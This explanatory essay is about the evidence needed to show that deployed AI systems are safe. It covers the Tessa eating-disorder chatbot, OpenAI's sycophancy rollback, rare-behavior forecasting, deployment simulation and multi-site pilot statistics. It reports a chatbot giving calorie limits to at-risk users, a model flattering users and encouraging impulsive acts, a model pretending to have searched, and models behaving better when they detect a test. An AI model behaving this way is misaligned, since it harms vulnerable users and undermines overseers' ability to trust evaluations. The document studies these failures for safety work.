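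Specialists can read every sentence of a scripted chatbot before users see it, but they can't foresee every comment that a sentence will answer. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team read transcripts each month, covering 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. Early versions of the chatbot sometimes praised harmful statements. When asked for a healthy eating goal, one user answered "Don't eat," and the scripted reply offered congratulations on the hard work. The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording and found only minor errors in the last 26,305 comments.

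Some repairs caused new faults. After the team added a reminder message in January 2020, some users could no longer unsubscribe. Chan and colleagues advised others to keep reading transcripts even after a program is finished, because any later change might cause new problems.

The trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022), randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or a waiting list. Concerns about weight and shape fell by about 0.2 standard deviations more in the Tessa group at both three and six months. At six months, the odds of still being free of an eating disorder were 2.13 times as high with Tessa (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). Depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups.

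This is good evidence that the scripted program helped, at least compared with no program, but weaker evidence that it was safe. If half of the women used Tessa and none came to harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.9% on the rate of harm.

### A new feature in a running service

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass then made a "systems upgrade" that included an "enhanced question and answer feature." The feature used generative AI, so Tessa could compose replies that nobody had written in advance. Futurism's *We were not consulted about that, and we did not authorize that* dates the upgrade to later in 2022, when the public was already using the chatbot.

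In May 2023, NEDA was about to close its telephone helpline and was promoting Tessa as a resource. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Its replies soon included a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. Such advice is common in diet programs but can worsen an eating disorder. The psychologist Alexis Conason got similar replies. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots.

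The main reason to think Tessa was safe was that specialists had approved every reply, and after the upgrade that was no longer true. Evidence about generated replies has to come from testing a sample of them. The trial included none, so it puts no upper bound on the risk of a harmful generated reply.

The users had changed too. The trial enrolled women who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not yet have one, but a charity that offers a chatbot while closing its helpline will attract many people who are already ill.

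### Who knew about the change

The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that Cass had added the AI component to its chatbots generally, including Tessa. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told NEDA about the upgrade and that NEDA would not have approved it. Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, told Michigan Public that NEDA's contract covered the change. Both accounts could be true if the contract allowed upgrades and nobody at Cass told NEDA about this one.

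The researchers don't seem to have known either. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the team, could only guess that there was a bug or that someone had turned on a feature, according to KSHB's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'*. A NEDA spokeswoman had earlier assured reporters that Tessa "can't go off script," according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*.

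One warning had come in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorder organization complained that Tessa had urged her to eat "healthy" snacks and avoid "unhealthy" ones. Rauws said this reply came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that NEDA had reported a faulty reply from the generative feature in early 2023, but Thompson did not know which case he meant. If the people responsible for a chatbot can't agree on which replies are in its script, they can't tell how far a trial of the script applies to the chatbot.

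Cass also cited outside causes. Rauws told HuffPost, in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that traffic to Tessa had surged by 600%, and Thompson said Cass had told her that bad actors had tried to trick the chatbot. A surge might explain why several people got harmful replies in the same week. But Maxwell had asked an ordinary question, and no attacker could have gotten calorie limits from a script that didn't contain any.

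Thompson told VentureBeat that NEDA had not seen anything like this among the 5,289 people who had used Tessa. She gave Gizmodo a figure of more than 2,500. With no failures, these counts would put upper bounds of 0.06% and 0.12% on the failure rate per user. Neither bound is valid for the upgraded version, because the counts may include many people who used Tessa before the upgrade. NEDA also could not have seen failures that nobody reported, and a user who wants to lose weight may welcome dieting advice rather than report it.

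Thompson also told HuffPost that harmful messages would be unacceptable even 0.1% of the time. To support a claim that the rate was lower, specialists would have had to read about 3,000 independent replies from the new version and find none harmful. That is not much work, since Chan and colleagues report that each of their reviewers spent two hours or less a month reviewing 4,000 to 5,000 lines of transcript.

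### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Unlike NEDA, OpenAI changed its chatbot itself and tested the new version before releasing it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the ChatGPT update. Staff first tested the model on stored questions about subjects such as math and coding, and on others that tested its personality. The results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, but also covered some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, giving some users the update while others kept the old version. Those who tried the update seemed to like it.

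Staff experts also chatted with the model at length, and some said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy for some time, but its release process included no test for it. The company decided to release the update because users had responded well.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

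Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of the update, and that one, known as HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to prolong conversations and validated users with over-the-top language. OpenAI later withdrew HH and went back to a version from March. That version was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic, so the rollback removed the worst of the problem but not all of it.

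OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately but together made the model sycophantic. One change added a training reward for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

### Why users' approval hid the harm

People who enjoy flattery rate it highly, so flattery looks like an improvement in a test based on ratings. A larger A/B test would not have corrected this. The test was also too similar to the training, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' ratings and then used ratings to help decide whether to release it. A model trained to win approval is likely to do well on such a test even if it has become worse in other ways.

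The number of users who return every day has a similar weakness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a rise in daily use is not evidence that users are doing well.

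Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people, even if those people give honest ratings. Suppose an update raises satisfaction by 1 point on a 100-point scale for 99.93% of users and lowers it by 50 points for the other 0.07%. The average change is:

0.9993 × 1 − 0.0007 × 50 ≈ 0.96

The update would look like an improvement of almost a full point.

To catch the flattery, OpenAI needed a different measure more than a bigger sample. Flattery was common enough that users began complaining right away, so a test with a modest number of conversations would probably have found the problem if someone had scored them for sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

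OpenAI now calls the release the wrong decision. The testers' unease was a good reason to wait a few days and find out what felt off, especially since delaying an update to a working product does users little harm. Still, the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because experts who dislike a new tone are sometimes mistaken, and a company that held back an update after every such comment would also block good ones.

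### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block releases over problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality. It committed to blocking a release based on qualitative warnings even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and give direct feedback, and to announce even small changes to its models.

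In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that an October update cut the rate of undesirable responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65% compared with the August version. OpenAI also added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

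These tests are harder to score than a math test. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular responses were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. The commercial pressure also remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

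### Rare crises among 800 million users

Some harms are too rare for a small test to find, even if it measures the right thing. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, cites this figure alongside Altman's statement that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

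If a pilot's users resemble ChatGPT's, the chance that none of its n users shows such signs in a given week is (1 − 0.0007)^n.

| Users in one week | Expected number with possible signs | Chance that there are none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 7 | 0.1% |
| 800 million | 560,000 | effectively 0 |

So a pilot with 1,000 people has an even chance of including nobody in this condition. It would need about 4,300 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and one case isn't enough to show how the chatbot affects people in a crisis.

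The figure covers people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. In any group of 800 million people, some will have psychosis or mania regardless of chatbot use, and a good reply may help them. But if a chatbot made matters worse for 1 in 100 of the people in distress, it would harm 5,600 people a week, or about 1 in 143,000 users. A one-week pilot would need about 430,000 users to have a 95% chance of including even one of them.

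OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the estimate significantly, and that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases. As with the newborn screening test, even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than true ones when real cases are this rare.

The number of people at risk may be much larger than the number who show signs in a given week. Mental health professionals told The New York Times that OpenAI may be understating the danger, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. At 5%, a pilot with 1,000 users would include about 50 such people, but it could still miss the harm if a delusion takes months of conversation to develop.

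Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to a hospital and three died. Reporters can show that such cases exist, but not how often they occur or how many would have happened anyway. To find out, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use the chatbot.

### Forecasting rare behavior from small tests

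A developer can't give a new model to hundreds of thousands of people just to find out whether it is safe. Several research teams have tried to estimate the rate of rare behavior from much smaller tests.

The rule of three uses only whether each test produced a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by measuring the probability that it produces the unwanted behavior. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer on the first try may get a dangerous one on the five-hundredth. Researchers can estimate the probability by repeating the query many times, or calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model.

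Jones and colleagues found that the probability for the riskiest query grows in a regular way as the number of queries increases. If p is that probability, then −ln p shrinks by about the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. In this made-up example, −ln p falls by a third each time:

| Number of queries | −ln p | p for the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% | Measured |
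| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% | Forecast |

No query in the test produces the behavior more than 1% of the time, but the developer can expect one query among 100,000 to produce it about 13% of the time. In practice, the team fits a line to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

The team tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the highest risk in 34% of cases. This is accurate enough to distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from 1 in 100,000, but not to show that a model meets a precise limit.

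The method assumes that people will send the same kinds of queries after release as in the test, so it wouldn't cover attackers who adapt to the model or the new users who came to Tessa when the helpline was closing. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. The method also requires defining the behavior first. To forecast sycophancy with it, OpenAI would have needed a way to score answers for sycophancy.

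Another approach is to make the rare event more common on purpose and then correct for having done so. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how researchers alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then give each harmful answer a weight:

weight = chance that the original model gives this answer ÷ chance that the unsafe version gives it

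Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate for the original is (50 × 0.001) ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about this size. Without the unsafe version, they would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. Each estimate applies to a single query, and it will be too low if the original model fails in ways that the unsafe version rarely does.

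Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behavior in stages. They find the prompts that produce the most extreme tenth of responses, for example, then search similar prompts for the most extreme tenth of their responses, and so on. Three such stages reach behavior with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The method can work with as few as 200 tests and needs no access to a model's inner workings. The team used it to study responses that run on far too long or repeat themselves. The method generates its prompts artificially, though, and the team cautions that the probabilities allow fair comparisons between models but don't estimate how often the behavior will occur in real use.

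### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has since tried a more direct way to predict what an update will do. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about what the new model had done. After the release, the team ran the same checks on real conversations to test the predictions.

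When a kind of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older tests were right 54% of the time. The older tests use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. The simulation's predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

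The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. The simulation predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers may be able to fix. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, though it did better for the behaviors that changed most.

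Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognize a test, which matters because a model that detects a test may behave better in it than with the public. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, it labeled as tests at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests and 5.4% of real ones. It labeled simulated conversations as tests at a rate close to that for real ones.

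Cass could have done a similar check on Tessa before switching on the generative feature, by running past users' comments through the new version and asking eating disorder specialists to read the replies. Those users had been following a script, so their comments may have included few open questions like Maxwell's. But if the new version tended to give dieting advice when someone mentioned food or weight, the specialists would probably have noticed.

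OpenAI's method would be less useful for harms that build up slowly, because it generates only one new reply per conversation. It could have caught the flattery of April 2025, given a way to score it, but not a user's gradual loss of touch with reality over months. Predictions also go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior often varied more during one model's time in service than between models, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the model's instructions and other settings.

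Simulations can still miss the rarest failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 90% chance of missing it. OpenAI would need about 30 million simulated conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the riskiest conversations and correcting for this afterwards, but note that this could fail if a new model has abilities that old conversations don't bring out.

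## How many independent deployments a safety claim needs

OpenAI can replay old conversations because it runs ChatGPT for all its users. Hospitals, schools and employers each use AI with their own staff and routines, so a developer can learn little about one from another's records. The developer has to try the system in several places, and someone has to decide how many are enough.

*Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that, after a pilot, the cancer center is extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina locations. The agent had cut the share of calls that went directly to a triage nurse by nearly two thirds. This reduction measures the nurses' workload, not safety, because a call that the agent wrongly kept from a nurse counts toward it as much as one that the agent handled well. If a pilot like this had also looked for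 harm and found none, how much could we infer about safety at the locations that took no part?

### Counting each site as one trial

Call a site bad if the system would cause unacceptable harm there, and good otherwise. If a developer picks n sites at random and all of them turn out to be good, the formula behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the share of bad sites:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

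| Sites tried, all good | Upper bound on the share of bad sites |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The 95% in the top row means that if 95% of sites were bad, a developer who picked one at random would still land on a good one 5% of the time. It does not mean that most sites are probably bad. A single success therefore rules out very little. People who trust the system after one good pilot may have sound reasons, but most of their confidence must come from something else.

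If some sites turn out to be bad, the developer needs more sites to support the same claim. To show that fewer than 5% of sites are bad, it needs 59 sites if all of them are good, 93 if one is bad and 124 if two are.

The formula is too cautious for a small group of sites, because a pilot can cover much of the group. Suppose an organization has eight clinics, tries a system at four of them chosen at random, and finds all four good. It can be 95% confident that no more than three of the other four are bad. If it tries six and finds all six good, it can be equally confident that no more than one of the last two is bad. So even in a small group, the organization can't say much about the untried clinics until it has tried most of the eight.

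### Why more patients can't replace more sites

Developers often find it easier to add patients at a hospital that already uses their system than to sign up another hospital. But patients at one hospital share doctors, software settings and routines, so each additional patient there adds less information than a patient from another hospital.

How much less depends on ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of two people at the same site. ρ equals the share of all variation in outcomes that comes from differences between sites. It ranges from 0, when people at the same site have outcomes no more alike than people at different sites, to 1, when everyone at a site has the same outcome.

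Suppose a study covers k sites with m people each, and outcomes have a variance of σ². The variance of the study's average is:

ρσ² ÷ k + (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ km

The left-hand term comes from differences between sites, and only more sites can reduce it. The other term comes from differences between people at the same site. With N independent people, the variance would be σ² ÷ N. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives the effective sample size, the number of independent people who would carry as much information as the study does:

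effective sample size = km ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.05, 10,000 patients at one site provide about as much information as 20 independent patients (10,000 ÷ 500.95). The table splits the same 10,000 patients in different ways.

| Sites × patients at each | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10,000 | 99 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 × 1,000 | 910 | 196 | 99 |
| 100 × 100 | 5,025 | 1,681 | 917 |
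| 1,000 × 10 | 9,174 | 6,897 | 5,263 |

A single site provides no more information than 1/ρ independent people would, however many patients it has. When ρ is 0.05, the limit is 20 people, and the first 19 patients provide half of that information. A hospital that runs its pilot for another year therefore learns more about itself but almost nothing more about hospitals in general.

Even a correlation (ρ) of 0.05 allows error rates to differ widely between sites. If a system makes an error with 10% of patients on average, the error rates at different sites would have a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points (the square root of 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.90). Many sites would have rates below 4% or above 16%.

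A pilot at one site can't measure ρ because it has no other site for comparison, so the developer has to use a value from similar products. Even two or three sites would give only a crude estimate.

The hospital that treated the 10,000 patients can still use the data from all of them to estimate how often the system fails on its own patients.

### Rare harms at a few sites

The effective sample size describes how precisely a study measures an average. For rare harms, the chance of observing none during a pilot is often more useful to calculate.

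Suppose a system harms no patients at nine in ten sites but harms 1% of patients at the rest, perhaps because those sites connect it to their records incorrectly. Across all sites, it harms 1 patient in 1,000. A developer tries it on 1,000 patients at randomly chosen sites.

| How the 1,000 patients are split | Chance that the pilot finds no harm |
|---|---|
| 1 site with 1,000 | 90% |
| 10 sites with 100 each | 52% |
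| 100 sites with 10 each | 38% |
| 1,000 sites with 1 each | 37% |

If an AI system is unsafe at one site in ten, a developer who pilots it at a single site chosen at random has a 90% chance of missing the problem sites. The pilot's result depends almost entirely on which site the developer picks, and even a million patients there would not change the 90%.

Suppose each site independently has a 10% chance of being bad, meaning that the system harms 1% of patients there, and that the system harms no one at other sites. If ten sites each treat 100 patients, the chance that a given site reports no harm is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99^100, or 93.7%, and the chance that all ten report no harm is 0.937^10, or 52%. With 1,000 patients at each site, the chance that all ten report no harm falls to 35%. Adding more patients per site can't lower it further, because there is a 35% chance that none of the ten sites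 is bad.

The correlation ρ in this example is only about 0.009, yet it reduces 1,000 patients at one site to an effective sample of about 100. When harms are rare, ρ can be tiny even if a few sites have a serious problem.

A developer that wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of harm can choose between several designs.

| Patients at each site | Sites needed | Total patients |
|---|---|---|
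| 10 | 312 | 3,120 |
| 100 | 46 | 4,600 |
| 300 | 30 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 29,000 |

The design with the fewest patients is rarely the best. Each new site needs a contract, training and a connection to its records, so 312 sites would usually cost far more than 46. Having more patients at each site also helps the developer understand a failure. With only 10 per site, the developer could not tell from one case of harm whether the site was bad or just unlucky.

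### Heart-risk models and the next hospital

All these calculations depend on how much sites really differ. The best figures come from models that predict the risk of heart disease or its complications, because researchers have tested many of them in several places. van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, analyzed 469 such models from a registry at Tufts Medical Center in Boston. The models had 1,603 external validations between them, but about half of the models had only one, and 15% had five or more.

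One of the models, CRUSADE, predicts major bleeding in patients with certain kinds of heart attack. In its first external validation, in Spain, it had an AUC of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.87), so a hospital that read this study could reasonably have expected an AUC of at least 0.77. Researchers then tested CRUSADE eight more times, and van Leeuwen and colleagues put the average of all nine results at 0.69, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.76, entirely below the first study's interval.

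The first study wasn't necessarily wrong, but its interval covered only chance differences between groups of patients at the same site. It left out τ, the standard deviation of a model's true AUC across sites. For CRUSADE, τ was about 0.09, and across the 469 models it averaged 0.055.

τ determines how well anyone can forecast the result at the next site. If s is the standard error of the average AUC, the 95% prediction interval is:

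average ± 1.96 × √(s² + τ²)

Adding sites reduces s but does not change τ. The table shows the effect for a model with a τ of 0.055, assuming each validation has a standard error of 0.03.

| Sites tested | Margin for the average site | Margin for the next site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.12 | ±0.16 |
| 5 | ±0.05 | ±0.12 |
| 10 | ±0.04 | ±0.11 |
| 50 | ±0.02 | ±0.11 |
| 500 | ±0.005 | ±0.11 |

Testing a model at more than ten sites hardly improves the forecast of how it will perform at the next one. A model with an average AUC of 0.70 could have an AUC anywhere from about 0.60 (poor) to 0.80 (good) at a new site. After nine validations of CRUSADE, the prediction interval for the next hospital ran from 0.50, no better than guessing, to 0.89. EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model that came to predict far too many deaths in Britain and Ireland, has had 83 validations in this registry. Its average AUC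 is now known very precisely, but a new hospital still can't be sure what AUC it will get.

The usual statistical methods can conceal this. They set τ to zero when there is only one validation, because a single validation gives no information about it, and they often still estimate it at zero when there are two or three. The resulting intervals are much too narrow. van Leeuwen and colleagues recommend starting from the spread across the registry and updating it with whatever results a particular model has. When they tested this approach by predicting validations they had left out, close to 95% of the results fell within the 95% intervals.

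The sepsis alarms varied by a similar amount. The AUC of Epic's first version had a standard deviation of about 0.07 across nine hospitals in one network, and almost none of that variation was due to chance. The prediction interval for a tenth hospital would run from roughly 0.49 to 0.82.

Most AI systems have no registry like this, and a value of τ for heart-risk formulas may not apply to a chatbot. A stable AUC would not establish safety either. Van Calster and colleagues note that the accuracy of the predicted risks usually varies more between places than the AUC does.

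A hospital can narrow the forecast by testing the model on its own patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the rarer outcome. With 100 such patients among 1,000, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.03. Combining this local result with a well-established average from other sites narrows the margin from ±0.11 to ±0.05. Studies at other sites could not narrow it that far on their own, however many there were.

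### Which sites go first

The site-count formula assumes the developer picks sites at random. In practice, sites volunteer, or developers approach the ones they expect to do well.

Even ten trials can be a poor guide to how a program will perform elsewhere. Opower, a US company, mailed households reports that compared their electricity use with their neighbors' and suggested ways to save. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied 111 randomized trials of these reports, covering 8.6 million households. He used the first ten trials to predict the savings in the next 101, and the predictions were much too high.

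Allcott's two methods for forecasting from the first ten trials overstated the later savings by 0.40 and 0.64 percentage points of electricity use. These errors are large, since savings across all 111 trials averaged 1.31%. They occurred even though the first ten trials covered 508,000 households around the country and Allcott adjusted for differences such as electric heating and swimming pools. They are also too large to blame on luck, because if Opower had picked ten of the 111 sites at random, their average would usually have been within 0.3 points of the overall one.

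Allcott found several reasons. Electricity companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas adopted the program earlier, and their customers responded more to it. Many companies began with the households that used the most electricity, and so had the most to save, before expanding to others. For-profit companies tended to join later and had smaller savings, perhaps because customers paid less attention to these companies. An even earlier experiment in a wealthy California suburb, with about 300 homes and notices hung on doors by hand, had effects three to six times as large as those in Opower's first ten trials.

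The same paper also gives a surgical example, which concerns deaths rather than benefits. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation for hardening of the carotid artery in the neck. Only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part. The results were good, and use of the operation nearly doubled. Wennberg and colleagues later found significantly higher death rates at hospitals that had not been in the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some patients.

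Allcott compared 4,653 US hospitals and found that those hosting trials were larger, more urban and better equipped, and had lower death rates from heart attacks and pneumonia. An AI system that depends on specialists acting promptly may well be safer in these hospitals than in a small rural one.

The bias can also work against the product. Trial hospitals also had higher rates of complications, possibly because they treat sicker patients, and Epic's sepsis alarm did worse where more patients had several illnesses. A pilot of that alarm at a leading academic center could have made it look worse than it would be elsewhere. A buyer therefore can't correct early results by subtracting a fixed amount. It has to ask how the early sites differ from its own and whether those differences affect the harm in question.

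Starting with favorable sites can be sensible. Allcott points out that a company that can serve only a few places gets the most benefit by starting with those that will respond best. It also makes sense to start a risky AI system where staff are most likely to catch mistakes. But treating the results as if they came from typical sites is an error.

Inviting sites at random solves only part of the problem, because sites can refuse. Researchers testing a US job training program approached 200 of its 600 sites, and only 16 eventually agreed. A developer can at least test at the main types of site it plans to serve. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of ovarian cancer models at 17 centers in seven countries, in which every model ranked patients better at specialized cancer centers (AUCs of 0.90 to 0.95) than elsewhere (0.85 to 0.93). A pilot confined to cancer centers would have missed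 this difference.

Good evidence from other sites can still be better than poor local evidence. For the Opower program, Allcott found that randomized trials at other sites predicted a site's energy savings better than non-randomized estimates from the site itself. A hospital can easily check how well a model ranks its own patients, but a good trial elsewhere may give a better estimate of the model's effect on deaths than comparing the hospital's own deaths from one year to the next.

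### Pilots that end quietly

Buyers also see only some pilots. *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nebraska Medicine, a health system, shelved an AI tool for its cancer registry because the tool was only about 80% accurate. In *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026), technology executives describe dropping products such as fall-detection cameras and a virtual guide for patients. Some failed because patients ignored them, and others became redundant when Epic added similar features.

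These executives spoke publicly, but most organizations have little reason to announce a failed pilot, and vendors have good reason to keep one quiet. Suppose 20 hospitals try a system, it works at 10 of them, and only those 10 publish their results. A buyer who counts ten successes in ten attempts would calculate an upper bound of 26% on the share of bad sites, when the true share among the hospitals that tried it is 50%.

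Counting pilots when they begin keeps the ones that never report results in the total. If a vendor lists every site before its pilot starts, a buyer can ask about any that didn't report. The buyer can also ask how many customers tried the product and stopped using it, though some will have stopped because of cost rather than harm.

### Two trials for a new drug

Drug regulators have long had to decide how many trials to require. In 1962, Congress required manufacturers to prove that their drugs work through "adequate and well-controlled investigations." The FDA took the plural to mean at least two trials, each convincing by itself. A 1997 law confirmed that the agency could also accept one trial with supporting evidence.

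The FDA's *Providing Clinical Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (1998) gives four reasons for wanting independent confirmation. A trial can have a hidden bias, succeed by chance, depend on the place or the investigator for its result, or, in rare cases, be fraudulent. The agency called dependence on a particular site the main reason to insist on independent studies. It also warned that an exact repetition may share the original's biases, so a trial with a different design can be more convincing. The polyp detection trials, for example, may have shared a bias from the extra effort of enthusiastic doctors.

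In February 2026, two senior FDA officials announced that one trial plus supporting evidence would become the default for drug approval. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) accepts the statistical case for requiring two trials. If a drug does nothing, one trial will wrongly favor it about 250 times in 10,000, and two trials will both do so about 6 times in 10,000 (0.025², or 0.0625%). But Prasad and Makary argue that researchers now understand how most new drugs act on the body, and that this knowledge, together with effects on blood tests and other measures, can replace the second trial. A second trial also costs tens of millions of dollars and can take years.

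The strength of that argument depends on how likely it was, before the trial, that the drug worked. The table shows what share of positive results would be false, assuming a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time.

| Chance beforehand that the drug works | False share after one positive trial | False share after two positive trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |
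| 80% | 0.7% | 0.02% |

One trial of a drug that already had an 80% chance of working is as reliable as two trials of a drug that had a 10% chance. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft published in June, likewise warns that a single trial at the usual threshold may not give enough protection against false conclusions when the drug's mechanism is poorly understood.

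The change is smaller than the announcement suggests. Prasad and Makary note that most cancer drug approvals were already based on single trials. *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the FDA had already approved many drugs on one trial with supporting evidence. It adds that the draft could shift the burden onto the FDA to justify requiring a second trial. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy.

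An AI developer can't take this as a precedent for relying on one pilot. Under the draft, a single persuasive trial should enroll a broad group of patients at multiple sites and have a comparison group, which pilots like AMIE's lack. The draft also covers only whether a drug works, and the FDA assesses safety separately. The table covers only chance, and knowing how a drug works doesn't show that results from an unusual hospital will hold at others.

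Results from one site are also more likely to hold at another for drugs than for most AI systems. A pill has the same ingredients everywhere, and its effect depends mostly on the patient's body, while an AI system's effect also depends on local records and on what staff do with its output. Prasad and Makary say the FDA may still require more than one trial for a treatment with a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action," which is also a fair description of a chatbot built on a large language model.

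### What different claims require

The table lists the evidence needed for several claims at 95% confidence, if no failures occur.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The system harms fewer than 1 patient in 100 at this site | 299 patients at this site |
| It harms fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 at this site | About 3,000 patients at this site |
| It is safe at more than half of all sites | 5 sites |
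| It is safe at more than 9 sites in 10 | 29 sites |
| It is safe at more than 19 sites in 20 | 59 sites |
| Fewer than 1 site in 10 has a harm rate of 1% or more | 46 sites with 100 patients each, or 30 sites with 300 each |
| It harms fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 on average across sites, if ρ is 0.01 | About 60 sites with 100 patients each |

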